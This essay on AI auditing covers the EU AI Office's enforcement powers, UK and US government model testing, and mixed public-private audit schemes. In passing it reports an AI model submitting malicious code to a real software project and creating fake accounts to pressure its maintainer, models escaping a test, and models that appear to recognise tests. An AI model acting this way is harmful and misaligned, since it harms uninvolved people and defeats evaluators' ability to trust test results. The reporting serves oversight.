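### What the EU AI Office can do, and what it has done

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, gained new powers over their developers on 2 August 2026. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

The European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of an AI model. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

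A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but compliancehub.wiki lists both refusals among the offences that carry the full penalty, which matches the text of Article 101. A lower maximum might make it worthwhile for a developer to hide a serious fault.

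The value of legal powers was clear before the Office had them. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers too. The interviews and the channel could give auditors the access to people that Maurice Chiodo considers essential.

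So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. There seems to be no public record yet of a formal evaluation of a model.

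Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office sent the two companies requests about their models' break-ins over the summer. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. But it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. A regulator can use its powers only where the law allows, whereas a company can invite a private auditor to examine anything.

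The Office is also short of people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts its safety unit at just over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names five groups of large-scale risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
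- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

Testing one model for all five at once would occupy 60 people if each took a dozen auditors, the upper end of the estimate by Stein and colleagues. That is more than the whole unit, which also has other work. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office but doesn't make up for a lack of full-time staff. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

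Politics affects enforcement too. The New York Times found that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology. Even without clients to please, a public auditor may have to wait for politicians to decide how strict it should be.

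### Government tests in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. Its work shows that a well-staffed public tester can discover a great deal but can also cause problems.

In a July 2026 test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and said no harm resulted.

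*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes how AISI replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. An auditor who only asked the model about its values would have been reassured.

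Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour.

AISI published results that embarrassed a developer whose cooperation it benefits from, which is a good sign of independence. But the person who maintained the project had not agreed to take part in a test. Public testers also need someone to check their work, because being independent of AI companies doesn't make them careful.

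The United States has been much less open. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

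The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could assist attackers. But the government could withhold such details and still publish its criteria, the names of its testers and general reasons for its decisions. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because of a political dispute, or whether a released model had passed a demanding test.

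Thirty days is also a short time to assess a new and complex model, and the framework is unlikely to reveal much about models that a developer uses only internally. The government's main advantage over a private tester is its power to stop a release, which Anthropic has experienced. Because that power is so strong, it is more important for the public to know how officials use it.

### Combining public and private auditors

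A government doesn't have to choose between doing every audit itself and leaving the work to firms that companies hire. It can control different parts of a private audit:

| What the state does | What this can improve | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses or registers auditors | Competence and basic independence | Companies can still choose the most lenient licensed firm |
| Assigns an auditor to each company | The incentive to report faults | The assigned auditor may be careless or lack the right skills |
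| Inspects or repeats some audits | The quality of the evidence | Inspectors may know less than the auditors |
| Does the most sensitive tests itself | Access to secrets and control over critical decisions | Staff shortages and political pressure |

California's planned register uses the first method, its proposed AB 1 uses the second, and the US board that inspects financial auditors uses the third. The methods work best together because each can make up for a weakness in the others. The Gujarat experiment, for example, combined assignment with repeat measurements and was backed by a regulator that could punish the plants.

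A public authority could keep a list of the hiring tools in use, assign private auditors to them and recalculate a sample of the results from the original records. This would need far fewer officials than a fully public system. It would also make clear which employers should have published an audit, something outsiders can't tell in New York.

For frontier models, a public body could run the tests that involve weapons or other secret information, and appoint private experts where it lacks skills. Accounting or assurance firms could check whether the developer follows its own procedures, and the public body could inspect their work. The firms and the public body would have to share their findings, because otherwise a private auditor might approve a company's safety procedures without knowing that officials had found a way around its safeguards.

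The division of work between public bodies and private auditors can change over time. Stein and colleagues found that in fields such as aviation and medicine, public bodies learned from their continued access to information, which let them write more standard guidelines and eventually leave some audits to private firms. A government that relies on private auditors from the start may never learn enough to judge their work. Companies with inside knowledge don't always share it, as Stein and colleagues illustrate with oil companies' research on climate change.

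This is a good reason for public bodies to do some audits of every new kind of risk themselves, even if private firms could do them more cheaply. The Dutch and New York cases suggest that a separate public auditor should check the regulator, because agencies don't always notice or correct their own failures.
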